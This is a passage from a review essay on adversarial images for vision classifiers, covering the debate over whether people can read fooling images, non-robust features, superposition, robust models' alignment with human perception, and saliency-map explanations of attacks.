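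Firestone compared the two measures to two ways of judging a diet. If 95% of dieters lose some weight, the diet is not totally ineffective, even if most lose very little. The average can also mislead, because a few people who lose a lot can hide many who gain a little. He also pointed out that readers probably assumed the guessing rate was 50%, so 88% is slightly more impressive against the true rate of 45%. He is right on both points. Counting subjects is a good way to refute the claim that people see nothing in the images, but it does not measure how much they see. After the review, the team withdrew the phrase "statistically unsound" and described the measures as answers to different questions.

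### A stricter count

A blogger who had heard Firestone present the data also distrusted the head counts. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* counts a subject only if the confidence interval around their score lay entirely above chance. The share of subjects who pass falls from 98% to 81.2% in the first experiment, from 91% to 31.3% in the second and from 88% to 47.4% in Experiment 3a. It falls from 81% to 8.4% for the static images, from 89% to 15.1% for the digits and from 83% to 16.3% for the 3D objects.

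These falls look worse than they are, because nearly half of all guessers can pass the original count, but at most a few in a hundred can pass the strict one. Firestone made this point about a similar analysis in the Bristol team's draft, and the team then removed that analysis. The strict count also depends heavily on the number of trials. In the static experiment, each subject had only eight trials and the blogger's code uses a 99% interval, so a subject needed five matches to pass. A guesser averages one match, and someone with a real but modest ability would usually fail.

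The code also seems to keep subjects whom Zhou and Firestone had dropped for answering too fast. That may be why the Bristol draft reported 57.76% for Experiment 3a while the blog reported 47.4%.

The blogger's most useful finding is that subjects answered "8" very often, whichever wrong digit the network had given. That habit alone would not raise average agreement if the network's wrong digits were evenly spread, but it suggests that many people were not reading the individual alterations. Average agreement was 16%, against 11.1% for guessing, so such reading could explain few of the answers.

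### Which images people agreed on

In the 48-label data, the Bristol team found agreement above chance on 27 images and "at or below chance levels" on the other 21. Firestone replied that agreement was numerically above chance on 39 of the 48, so it was probably too close to chance to classify on many of the 21. He added that the team's word "subset" made 27 of 48 sound small.

A few images are easy to read. The "chainlink fence" looks like a chain-link fence, and the team doubts anyone would call it uninterpretable. Others have a feature that fits the label, such as the repeated rectangles of the "computer keyboard". But for most images, people spread their answers over many labels. The network's label was the most popular answer for only 25% of images when people guessed the machine's answer, and for about 21% when they named the picture themselves. On average, the network's label ranked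 ninth or tenth out of 48.

Ninth place is far from first, but guessing would put the label around 24th. The ranking also fits the results with two options. When the foil is random, the score estimates how often people prefer the network's label to another label from the set. That score was 74%, close to the roughly 80% implied by ninth or tenth place. The two sides' numbers are therefore compatible, since people usually find the network's label a better fit than most others but seldom the best fit. If the 48 labels are typical of AlexNet's full list of 1,000, a label that people prefer to 80% of the others would still have about 200 ahead of it.

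### Foils that fit the picture

The team's first experiment used harder foils. They took ten of the 48 images, avoiding any that plainly depicted their label. For each image, one hundred people chose between the network's label and three foils that seemed to share a visible feature with the image. For a fluorescent orange curve that the network labels "volcano", the foils were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Another hundred people chose between the network's label and three labels drawn at random from the original 48.

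People chose the network's label 49.8% of the time with random foils and 28.5% of the time with competing foils. The second figure is barely above the 25% expected from guessing, though the difference was statistically reliable. The network had given the same labels more than 99% confidence when choosing among all 1,000. The team concludes that a feature such as the orange curve lets people narrow the labels to a plausible group, but not to a single one.

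Firestone replied that he and Zhou had already used the network's second choice as a foil and shown that harder foils lower agreement. The team does not think the second choice was hard enough. A network that assigns over 99% of its probability to one label has very little left for the others, so its second choice need not be the label that people find most tempting.

His better objection was that the experiment came close to "double-dipping", because the researchers picked foils that they thought fitted the images and then found that other people agreed. The team accepted that this was a risk and does not claim that agreement would be near chance if people could see all 1,000 labels. It relies on the fall from 49.8% to 28.5%. It had also left out foils close in meaning to the network's label, such as "acoustic guitar" for "electric guitar", to avoid biasing the result towards its own conclusion.

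The fall is convincing evidence that random foils inflate people's scores. But people who scored near 25% may still have seen something in the images, because that score means "volcano" seemed to them about as good as three labels picked for their fit. That is not a bad result for one label out of 1,000, though how good it is depends on whether the foils were the best available or just plausible, which the experiment did not measure.

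The comparison between people's confidence and the network's is also uneven. In an earlier conference paper, *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2019) asked people how sure they were of their answers, and the ratings were far below the network's 99.6%. But an evolutionary algorithm had selected these images for the network's confidence, not for people's.

### Another image with the same label

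People and the network might agree on some images because they share an idea of certain categories, such as fences or keyboards. If so, agreement should not depend much on which fooling image of the category people see. Nguyen and colleagues had produced five images for each label. For ten labels, the Bristol team asked 100 people which of the five looked most like the category and which looked least like it. Then 200 other people labelled either the ten best or the ten worst images, with random foils.

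People who saw the best images agreed with the network much more often than the 25% expected from guessing. Those who saw the worst images agreed reliably less often than that, so they preferred a random label to the network's. For "tile roof", agreement was 75% with the image from the first experiment and about 17% with a different one. The network was just as confident in both sets of images.

Firestone objected that anyone who looks for unreadable images will find some. He and Zhou had used the images as Nguyen and colleagues displayed them, and had written that an attack might always produce a mix of readable and unreadable images. In the draft Firestone reviewed, the researchers had chosen the best and worst images themselves. They ran the poll in response to the reviews. The poll made the choice less subjective, but the worst image in a set is still bound to show low agreement.

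The experiment does show that disagreements are easy to find. Among only five images per label, there was usually one that people rejected and the network classified under that label with over 99% confidence. So when people recognise one "tile roof" image, we can't infer that they and the network would label the same images as tile roofs.

### Digits and newly made static

The third experiment compared four kinds of fooling image from Nguyen and colleagues, with patterned and static images for both an ImageNet network and a network that reads handwritten digits. People chose from ten labels, so guessing would give 10% agreement. They agreed with the ImageNet network about 26% of the time. They agreed with the digit network 13.53% of the time on patterned images and 10.43% on static ones.

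Firestone pointed out that the first of those digit scores is still reliably above chance, and that few people offer digit networks as models of human vision. The team replied that subjects had simply favoured the answers "0" and "1", and that once the team allowed for this, agreement on 16 of the 20 digit images averaged 10.2%.

Agreement also varied widely among the images behind the ImageNet average. In the 2019 version of this experiment, Dujmović and colleagues found that agreement on single patterned images ranged from 5.05% to 58.59%. Firestone suspected that an obscure label explained one of the failures. Subjects may not know what a "lesser panda" is, and "red panda" might have helped them because the image has a red patch. The team replied that people also failed on "cheetah", "golden retriever" and "soccer ball". If the red patch had helped, subjects would again have been guessing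 from colour.

For the fourth experiment, the team made its own static images. They started from random pixels and took repeated gradient steps until AlexNet or ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, gave a chosen label more than 99% confidence. Two hundred people saw three of these images at a time, beside five photographs of the target object, and tried to pick the image that contained it. They performed at chance overall and did not do reliably better on any single image. People had done better with Zhou and Firestone's static images, but an evolutionary algorithm had produced those, and they contain small object-like clusters.

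Firestone called this the most interesting part of the paper and accepted the result, but it lacks one control. The reviewers had asked whether a second network would label such images any better than people do. If it would not, people's failure is weak evidence of how they differ from networks. The team responded with a further experiment on other images, but did not report how a second network labels these.

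### Can the eye explain the failures?

Firestone attributes the static images to the limited acuity of the eye, as he and Zhou had done for the panda. The Bristol team gives two reasons why acuity cannot be the main explanation for adversarial images in general. First, the same algorithm produced both the "tile roof" that people could read and the one that they couldn't, and it would be odd if the network used invisible detail only in the second. Second, many attacks change things that anyone can see, such as an object's colour or pose. The team thinks networks often rely on features that people "can see but ignore".

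Firestone accepts that the first reason applies to patterned images, but not to images that look like static. He cites the attacks that Elsayed and colleagues made with an artificial retina, which did influence people. That influence was small, so it is weak evidence that sharper eyes could read static, but acuity may still be part of the explanation.

One could test this by blurring the new static images as the eye does and giving them back to the network. If the network kept its labels, acuity could not explain why people fail, but if the labels changed, people and the network would not have been working from the same information.

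### Images that fool ten networks

The Bristol team acknowledges that when an adversarial image fails to transfer from one network to another, nobody concludes that the two work in fundamentally different ways. For its fifth experiment, it therefore looked for images on which networks agree. From 10,000 evolved images, it chose 20 that at least nine of ten networks gave the same label, with a median confidence of 92.61%. To find competing foils, it asked 20 people to write three labels for each image and picked similar labels from ImageNet's list.

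With random foils, people again chose the networks' label much more often than the 25% expected from guessing. With competing foils, they chose it slightly but reliably less often than 25% of the time. These results are close to those of the first experiment, whose images the team had not selected for transfer.

The experiment bears directly on the "knowable noise" conjecture, which has transfer as one of its conditions. Nguyen had written to Firestone that the 2019 results strengthened his own intuition that people can decipher such images well. If transfer made images easier to read, agreement should have risen, but it stayed the same or fell.

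But the selection of the 20 images is a problem, because Dujmović first removed any that he judged to be real examples of their label and so not adversarial. If transfer tends to produce images that look like their labels, he removed the best evidence for the conjecture. Knowing how many he removed would help a good deal in judging the result.

The team also found that two networks drawn at random agreed on an image more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person agreed about 10% of the time. The 10% figure seems too low. If people chose the networks' label slightly less than 25% of the time, and nearly every network gave that label, it should be nearer 20%, though the gap is large either way. People agreed with each other more often than with the networks, which suggests that they saw something in common in the images, and that it often led them to choose a different label from the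 networks.

### How strong the original claim was

Part of the dispute is about what Zhou and Firestone set out to show. Firestone says they were disputing the 2014 paper's statement that it is "possible to produce images totally unrecognizable to human eyes". Above-chance agreement is enough to refute that statement as a description of the published images, and even the small averages are above chance. Nguyen told him that the phrase "might have been an overstatement".

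The Bristol team reads the sentence literally, as a claim that such images are possible, and the new static images seem to support that claim. The 2014 paper also noted that some of its images become recognisable once people know the label. The team argues that Zhou and Firestone claimed more than a modest exception, since they wrote of "surprisingly universal agreement" and of human and machine classification being "robustly related".

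The sharpest disagreement is over superficial features. In his review, Firestone said that he and Zhou already believed that subjects make educated guesses from things like colour. The team pointed out that Zhou and Firestone had raised this possibility to test it with the network's second choice, and had then concluded that people can appreciate "deeper features" in the images. The team describes their paper correctly. Agreement of 61.6% when the foil was the network's second choice is weak evidence for "deeper features", and the competing foils make it weaker.

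Firestone's modest conclusion that people's intuitions about the published images are better than guessing still holds, and the Bristol team's own averages confirm it. The averages do not give the same support to the stronger claim that people and networks use the images in much the same way.

### A test fair to both sides

Researchers should choose foils by a rule that does not depend on what they expect. Random foils drawn from all 1,000 labels would show how high people rank the network's label, and foils chosen to fit the image would show whether people rank that label first. A study could report both results. To avoid selecting and testing foils with the same data, one group of people could propose the competing foils without knowing the network's label, as the 20 people did in the fifth experiment.

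Free naming would remove the foils. Those same 20 people wrote down their own labels, but the team used these labels only to find foils. It would be useful to know how often they included the network's label or something close to it. A low number would not settle the dispute, because free naming tests recognition, and Zhou and Firestone claim only resemblance.

Any score should also be compared with how often people agree with each other. Suppose two people shown the same fooling image chose the same label out of 48 15% of the time. Then 10% agreement with the network would be two-thirds of what another person achieves. Calling that "weak" would be misleading, though it would be fair if two people agreed 60% of the time. The Bristol team made this comparison only with competing foils. For the 48 labels, the team reports that answers to most images were spread fairly evenly, which suggests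 that people did not agree much with each other there either.

Under the blog post's much stricter standard, agreement implies a shared mechanism only if people match the network at the same high rate on every image. No two people would meet that standard on these images, and neither would many pairs of networks, because fooling images transfer poorly between different designs.

Choosing the images is the hardest part. The blogger argues that an image which resembles its label cannot test whether people share the network's mistakes, because the network has not made one. The Bristol team says much the same of the chain-link fence. That is reasonable for a single image, but it is circular as a rule for choosing images, since it discards the cases where people agree with the network and keeps the rest. A fairer test would sample the attack's output at random, including images like the fence,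 and report the share in which people can recognize the label.

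## Whether networks rely on image features that people do not use

People and a network may label an image differently because they give different weights to the same patterns, or because the network uses patterns that people don't. Experiments that count how often people choose the network's label cannot separate these explanations, since either would lower the count.

### Patterns that predict a label and break easily

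*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that ordinary photographs contain many patterns that predict the label well but can be reversed by a small perturbation. Networks learn these patterns because they help with the task, and an attacker can then exploit them.

The paper defines a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. It considers a task with two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and scales every feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

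$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho, \qquad \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation $\delta$ from the allowed set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma, \qquad \gamma > 0$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but an attacker can push its average agreement with the label below zero.

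An invented example shows how two features can be equally useful and yet differ in this way. Suppose a measure of ear shape averages +2 in photographs of cats and −2 in photographs of dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 within each animal. A faint texture averages +0.02 and −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Either feature alone sorts about 98% of the photographs correctly, and after scaling both have a $\rho$ of 0.89. If an attacker shifts each measurement by 0.05 in the wrong direction, the average agreement falls only to 0.87 for ear shape but to −1.34 for the texture, and a classifier that relied on the texture would get nearly every photograph wrong. Ordinary training does not favour ears over texture, because both predict the label equally well.

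These definitions don't refer to people, but Ilyas and colleagues add that non-robust features are incomprehensible to humans. People probably don't rely on them much, because they still recognise the original object in a perturbed photograph, so the features they mainly use must survive the perturbation. The small biases that Veerabadran and colleagues measured suggest that people may still be slightly sensitive to the others.

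### Learning from wrong labels

To test whether non-robust features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images that look mislabelled to people. They chose a target label for each training photograph and perturbed the photograph in 100 small steps to make an ordinary network give it that label. They then stored the altered photograph with the target label. A person would see a bird labelled "cat" and a cat labelled "deer" in the new training set.

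The total change to an image, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes, could be at most 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for a reduced version of ImageNet, which groups 203 of the usual labels into nine kinds of animal. A change of either size, spread evenly over the image, shifts each pixel's color values by about two brightness steps out of 255.

New networks learned from these images in the ordinary way. The test used unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

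| Training set | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on clean photographs from the reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed photographs, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed photographs, each class given the next class's label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be 10% accurate on CIFAR-10. When the target labels are random, the visible object does not help predict the label, so a network can learn little except from the perturbation. It classifies a clean photograph of a cat as "cat" because the training images labelled "cat" all contained a faint cat pattern, whatever they showed, and photographs of real cats contain that pattern too.

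The last row is the harder test because the visible object predicts the training label perfectly, but that rule fails on the test photographs. A network that learned to call cat-shaped things "deer" would get every clean cat wrong. The 43.7% accuracy means the network often used the faint patterns even though it could have used the visible ones.

The ImageNet scores are harder to compare with guessing, because dog breeds make up 118 of the 203 labels. If the test photographs follow that proportion, a network that always answered "dog" would score about 58%. But neither altered training set would push a network toward that answer, because "dog" was not the most common label in either.

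A companion experiment tried to remove the non-robust features instead. For each photograph, the researchers took an unrelated one and altered it until the layer just before an adversarially trained network's logits responded to both in the same way. They gave the altered photograph the first one's label. Since the unrelated photograph had no connection to that label, only features that the adversarially trained network uses should still predict the label.

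An ordinary network trained on these pictures classified 85.4% of clean CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, and 48.2% under an attack with a total budget of 0.25. Under the same attack, a network trained on the original photographs scored 4.5% and an adversarially trained one scored 82.5%. Changing only the training data produced a good part of the robustness gained from adversarial training, which suggests that the weakness comes partly from what the photographs contain and not only from how networks learn.

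This account may also explain why adversarial images transfer. Networks of different designs that learn from similar photographs tend to find the same faint patterns, so reversing a pattern misleads all of them. To check this, the researchers trained networks of five designs on the images with shifted labels that they had made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial images most often fooled the designs that had learned the most from this training.

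*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, concludes that the patterns cannot be accidents of one training set, because they predict the labels of new photographs. It gives two possible reasons why people fail to recognise them: human eyesight may not be sharp enough, or people may be unable to grasp fine patterns spread across a whole image. Magnifying the patterns would help if the problem were eyesight, but would do little if people could not make sense of them.

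### Errors that carry no such pattern

The wrong-label experiment shows that some perturbations contain useful patterns, but not that all do. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes a way to construct adversarial perturbations that exploit faults in one classifier and do not reflect any property of the data. These perturbations do not transfer to other networks, and a network cannot learn to classify clean photographs from them.

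Ilyas and colleagues accept the result and say it supports their explanation of transfer, since the perturbations that fail to transfer are also the ones from which a new network learns nothing. They claim only that non-robust features are one source of adversarial images, and that networks will stay vulnerable unless training discourages the use of such features. This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how many ordinary adversarial images come from each source.

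In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suggests that a perturbation towards "cat" might contain faint traces of robust cat features as well as non-robust ones. A new network trained on the wrong labels could learn these robust features and use them on clean photographs, where they are much stronger. Goh estimates that robust features can explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the version of the experiment with random labels.

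This objection is weaker against the version with shifted labels. In that version, the robust features of a bird are plainly visible and any robust trace of a cat is faint, so a network that relied on robust features would learn the wrong rule. If leakage does occur, the perturbation would contain a little of what people use to recognise cats, which would help explain why they chose the "cat" omelette slightly more often than chance. The original team writes in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that these and other comments helped refine its understanding of adversarial images.

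Some older explanations fit the results less well. If adversarial images came only from overfitting, where a network memorises quirks of its training photographs, perturbations would not teach a second network to classify new photographs. The explanation based on linear behaviour is compatible with non-robust features. It shows how many tiny changes can add up to a large one, but does not explain why certain directions of change carry information about cats.

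### Many features on the same neurons

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that adversarial examples result from how networks store features. A layer with $n$ neurons can represent more than $n$ features if each feature is a direction in the layer's activity, shared among many neurons. This is called superposition. With more than $n$ features, the directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. On a flat sheet of paper, for example, only two directions can be at right angles, so a third feature has to overlap with at least one of the others.

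When features overlap, activity in one spills into another. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $\vec{f}_i$, it adds

$$a_i \,\langle \vec{f}_i, \vec{f}_j \rangle$$

to the apparent strength of feature $j$. Few features are active in an ordinary photograph, so the spillover is small, and the network can learn a threshold that cuts it off. An attacker can instead raise many overlapping features by small amounts $\delta_i$. If $\epsilon_i$ is the overlap of each with the target feature, the total spillover is $\sum_i \delta_i \epsilon_i$, which can exceed the threshold even though every term is tiny. The perturbation would look like noise because the features it raises have nothing in common except their overlap with the target.

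Gorton and Lewis first tested this on small artificial models that were trained to compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. When each feature was active less often, the models represented more features. Among 30 such models, those with more features per neuron were generally easier to attack, except that vulnerability dipped when pairs of features shared one axis and pointed in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per neuron. In the models they compared, the average overlap between features was about half as large with adversarial training as without it.

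Nobody can measure superposition directly in a real image classifier, because that would require a full list of its features. Gorton and Lewis instead used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rebuild a classifier's activity from a small number of features at a time. The researchers expected rebuilding to be harder where more features overlap. The autoencoders did rebuild the activity of robust versions of ResNet-18 more accurately than that of the ordinary version. Attacks also made more features active. In the last stage of the network, the average number of active features rose from 126 for clean images to 351 under a multi-step attack, but only to 128 under a one-step attack.

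The artificial models are good evidence that superposition can make a network vulnerable. The evidence from ResNet-18 is weaker because, as the researchers acknowledge, they could not change the amount of superposition in it and measure the effect on robustness. They could not think of another reason why the activity of robust networks would be easier to rebuild. But if adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues would expect, there would be fewer features to rebuild, so both theories predict the result.

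If superposition explains most errors, a network might rely largely on the same features as people and make errors because it stores them too close together. The wrong-label experiment is a problem for this view. Gorton and Lewis suggest that perturbations contain mixtures of useful features that interfere with each other, and that this is why a new network can learn from them. They do not test the idea, and it isn't obvious why a mixture that exploits the way one network stores its features would teach a network of another design to recognise clean photographs.

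### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training discourages networks from using non-robust features. If those features were the only difference between people and networks, networks trained this way should classify images much as people do.

In *Strong and precise modulation of human percepts via robustified ANNs*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used robust models to design small changes to images. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability* that these changes significantly disrupted what people perceived, while perturbations from ordinary networks did not. The difference is probably one of degree, because perturbations from ordinary networks did bias people by a few percentage points in experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues. Still, if an image change designed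 only to alter a robust model's answer also alters people's answers, the model and people must both be responding to something in that change.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for image changes that matter to people but not to networks, the opposite of the mismatch that ordinary adversarial images reveal. A model metamer is an image that produces the same activity in a model as some natural image, although it may look quite different. If people cannot recognise the metamer, the model must be ignoring something that they need.

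The study supports both sides. Reznik and colleagues list it among the findings that the effects of images made with robust networks carry over to people. They also report its finding that how well people recognised a model's metamers closely matched how well other models did. When people could not recognise a metamer, other networks usually couldn't either. Much of what each model is insensitive to therefore seems specific to that model.

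McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, turned to brain activity. They used existing fMRI scans of four people who had each seen 1,000 photographs three times. The scans covered three brain regions, which respond mainly to faces, bodies and scenes. For each network, the researchers fitted a formula that predicts a region's response from the activity in one layer. They then looked for the small perturbation $\delta$ that changed the predicted response most:

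$$s = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} |r - \hat{r}|$$

Here $r$ is the prediction for the original photograph and $\hat{r}$ the prediction for the altered one.

The networks predicted brain responses to unaltered photographs about equally well, but they differed greatly in how easily a perturbation changed their predictions. For ordinary networks, a change too faint to notice could move a prediction to the extreme end of its range, and a perturbation made for one network had little effect on another. Perturbations changed the predictions of robust networks less. When the researchers allowed larger changes, people could also interpret the perturbations made for robust networks. For example, perturbations that raised the predicted response of the face region made the picture more face-like.

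McNeal and Ratan Murty did not scan the brains of people viewing the altered pictures. They describe their claims as "analytical and computational" and note that the effect of such targeted noise on real brain responses is unknown. They assume that a change people cannot notice should hardly affect the brain. This is plausible, but people's slight bias towards the "cat" omelette shows that faint perturbations can have some effect. The study is better evidence that robust models make sensible predictions than that the brain behaves as those models predict.

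Adversarial training also leaves some mismatches between networks and people. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) made large, visible changes to CIFAR-10 pictures while keeping the attacked network's answer correct. Many pictures became coloured noise, yet the network still labelled all of them correctly with almost full confidence. A second network, not used in the attack, labelled only 48.5% correctly. An adversarially trained network was no better protected against this attack than an ordinary one, which is consistent with adversarial training teaching a network to ignore small changes but not to notice large ones. The study mostly used the second network in place of human viewers, with only five people in a pilot study, so it gives little evidence of exactly when people stop recognising the pictures.

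### Images on which two robust models disagree

In tests like that of Gaziv and colleagues, researchers alter an image to change a model's response, then check whether people's responses change in the same way. They can do so even if people and the model rely on only some of the same features. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, devised a more demanding test. They searched for images that two models confidently place in different categories, then asked people which category was right. Because the models disagree, at least one of them must differ from people's judgments.

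The experiments used handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. According to Reznik and colleagues' summary, when a robust model was compared with an ordinary one, people's classifications tended to agree with the robust model's. This is some of the clearest evidence that adversarial training removes part of the difference between networks and people. When both models were robust, however, the search often produced images that people could not recognise. Such images also show a difference, but a classifier is trained to tell cats from ships, and not necessarily to tell either from a meaningless pattern.

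Reznik and colleagues therefore changed the search so that it would produce images with recognisable content. They used BigGAN, a network that generates pictures of ImageNet categories from a list of numbers, and searched over those numbers instead of over pixels. For two classifiers $f_\theta$ and $f_\phi$ with target categories $A$ and $B$, the search minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log f_\theta(A \mid x) - \log f_\phi(B \mid x)$$

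This value is small only when each classifier gives its own target a high probability. One picture the search produced is labeled a lion by one classifier and a garbage truck by the other.

The classifiers were four of the strongest robust ImageNet models: two convolutional networks (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L). The four models form six pairs, and eight categories give 56 ways to assign a pair two different targets. The researchers kept three images for each combination, 1,008 in total. Sixty people each judged 168 images, so every image received ten judgements. The participants chose between the two target categories and marked each answer as certain, hesitating or guessing. They did not know that the two options came from competing models.

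Interpreting the scores requires knowing the noise ceiling, which is the best score any model could get. If nine of ten people call a picture a frog and the tenth calls it a lion, a model can agree with at most 90% of them, by answering "frog". The researchers estimated the ceiling's lower bound by predicting each person's answer from the majority vote of the other nine people who saw the picture. For the upper bound, they included the person's own vote in the majority.

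Each model agreed with people about half the time on images made to target it, from 48.6% for ViT-B to 51.3% for ResNet-101. The majority vote of other people predicted the same answers with 85.0% to 86.8% accuracy. Confusing pictures do not explain the gap, because even when all ten people gave the same answer, the models agreed with them on only 45.3% to 54.5% of images. Among answers that people marked as certain, the models matched 48.0% to 52.6%, while other people's votes predicted at least 92.6%.

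The researchers also calculated a score, from −1 to 1, that takes confidence into account. It was slightly above zero for the convolutional networks (0.10 and 0.15) and not reliably above zero for the transformers. So when one of the convolutional networks strongly preferred a category, people were a little more likely to prefer it too.

### Why it matters which model the images target

The scores near 50% are partly a result of the study's design. The two targeted models always give opposite answers, and each person has to choose one of those answers. Exactly one model therefore agrees with the person on every trial, so the two models' scores must average 50% whatever people choose. The four scores in the study do average 50%.

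The design allowed the four models to score differently. If one of them had classified the pictures as people do, it would have scored about 86%, and the other three would have averaged about 38%. Reznik and colleagues confirmed this by simulation, replacing the human answers with answers based on one model's predictions. That model then scored between 85.5% and 87.9% on the images that targeted it. In the real data no model scored much higher than the others, so each was confidently wrong, judged by human consensus, on about half of the images that targeted it.

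A search aimed at a model finds errors peculiar to that model. Each of the four classifiers agreed with people more often, 64.6% to 72.0% of the time, when the images were made with pairs of the other three models. Testing a model only on images designed to fool other networks would therefore miss its worst disagreements with people.

Targeting also makes the comparison with people unfair, since nobody searched for images that would mislead one particular person. Reznik and colleagues credit Kriegeskorte with the idea that individual people may have odd weaknesses that stay hidden because researchers cannot run such a search on a brain. The fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that played no part in making the images. Their agreement with individual people ranged from 60.7% to 73.2%, averaging 67.3%, while two people who saw the same picture agreed 81.3% of the time.

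Corrected for guessing, these averages are about 35% for the models and 63% for another person, so the models scored a little over half as high. The gap is large, but the models still did far better than chance, and the images came from a search for cases on which robust models disagree.

The 17 models agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with people. The choice of images probably lowers this figure too. Even so, it doesn't support the idea that robust networks share a single way of classifying these pictures that people lack. The non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues are common to many networks, which is why attacks transfer. The features that remain after adversarial training seem to vary more between models.

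Across the 17 models, agreement with people had no clear relation to accuracy on clean images, accuracy under attack or model size. Reznik and colleagues attribute this to the limits of adversarial training, which constrains a model's answers only within a short distance of real photographs. BigGAN's pictures can be much further away, where the training does not directly set the boundaries between categories. This also explains how robust models can predict small shifts in human perception and still classify unusual pictures differently from people.

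The study measures labels, not the features behind them. Two systems could use the same features but combine them differently, and so draw different boundaries between lions and garbage trucks. The results show that adversarial training does not give a network human categories, but they don't show that robust models still use features that people ignore.

### What would settle the question

Human answers can be used for training as well as testing. Wei and colleagues generated digits on which networks were uncertain or gave different answers, and collected 116,715 judgements of them from 246 people. Before further training, one network's uncertainty was almost unrelated to how much people disagreed about a digit (a rank correlation of 0.08). After the network was trained on some of the human answers, the correlation on the remaining images was 0.74. At least for digits, a standard network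 can learn to predict how much people will disagree, so its design does not seem to be the obstacle. Similar gains with pictures based on ImageNet suggest that this isn't special to digits.

The same study comes close to the missing experiment, in which people are the targets. It fitted a separate model to each participant, then used pairs of these models to create digits that the two people should read differently. The method succeeded more often than a random baseline. If a similar search on photographs could make one person's answers differ greatly from everyone else's, the scores near 50% would look less like a failing unique to networks.

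Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, need to be tested separately. The classifiers in these experiments choose from fixed lists and mostly learned from ImageNet, so their scores cannot be assumed to apply to current systems. Reznik and colleagues mention that classifiers built from text-to-image generators make errors strongly similar to those of people, but it is not yet known whether the category boundaries they draw on ImageNet are also more like people's. A vision-language model could choose between the same two labels for the same 1,008 images, since the images and the human answers are public. The test would also need images made to target that model. The search method can produce them without access to the model's inner workings, as long as the model outputs a probability or score for each label.

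The most direct experiment on non-robust features would be to try teaching people to recognize them. Researchers could enlarge the perturbations until they are easy to see, let people practise sorting them by target label with feedback, and then test those people on new perturbations. If people learned the task, poor visibility would explain much of the difference between people and networks. If they failed after long practice while a network succeeded with the same patterns, that would be strong evidence that networks use something in images that people cannot.

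## The view that the maps show how an attack works

When an attack changes a network's answer, the network's attention maps often change too. Some researchers think this explains the error. In their view, the perturbation drew the network's attention away from the object, which led to the wrong label. If they are right, comparing the maps from before and after an attack could show how it worked.

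Most of the evidence comes from gradient saliency maps, which show how sensitive a label's score is to each pixel, and from Grad-CAM, which shows where a late layer's activity supports the label. Grad-CAM is a kind of class-activation map. A late layer holds its activity in a set of coarse grids, called feature maps, that each cover the whole image. Grad-CAM adds these grids up, giving each a weight for its importance to the label, then removes negative values and enlarges the result to the size of the image.

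### Conflicting saliency

Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack*, proposed this explanation and called it conflicting saliency. In their view, the attack works more by pulling the network's attention away from the object than by deceiving it about the object. They compare the attack to a magician who draws the audience's eyes to one hand while the other moves the ball.

The idea came from following the effects of one altered pixel through a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. At each layer, Vargas and Su subtracted the network's activity for the attacked image from its activity for the original and mapped the difference. In one successful attack, the difference grew from a small spot until it strongly affected more than a quarter of the last layer's map. The pixel's position mattered, since a successful change still fooled the network about 31% of the time when they moved it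 to a neighbouring pixel, compared with 3% for a pixel chosen at random.

However, the average difference in each layer was very similar for the 318 attacks that changed the label and the 682 that did not. In one failed attack, the altered pixel strongly affected the last layer, yet the network's confidence in the correct label fell only from 100% to 99%. Vargas and Su followed the pixel's influence forward through the network, whereas saliency maps work backwards from a label. They left the connection between the two methods as an open question.

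### Maps for the true and the wrong label

Kotyan and Vargas (2021), in *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, studied that question, again with a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They used one attack that changes a few pixels strongly and the multi-step attack of Mądry and colleagues, which changes every pixel slightly. For both clean and attacked images, they drew maps for the true label and for the wrong label the attack produced.

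Drawing both maps improves on the many comparisons that show only the map for whichever label the network predicts. A successful attack changes that label, so the before and after maps in those comparisons are for different labels and might differ even if the image had stayed the same.

| Attack | Kind of map | True label's map after the attack | Wrong label's map after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
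| A few pixels | Gradient saliency | Changes little | Moves to the altered pixels |
| A few pixels | Grad-CAM | Changes little | Moves towards or away from the altered pixels |
| Every pixel | Gradient saliency | Spreads out around the object | Spreads out around the object |
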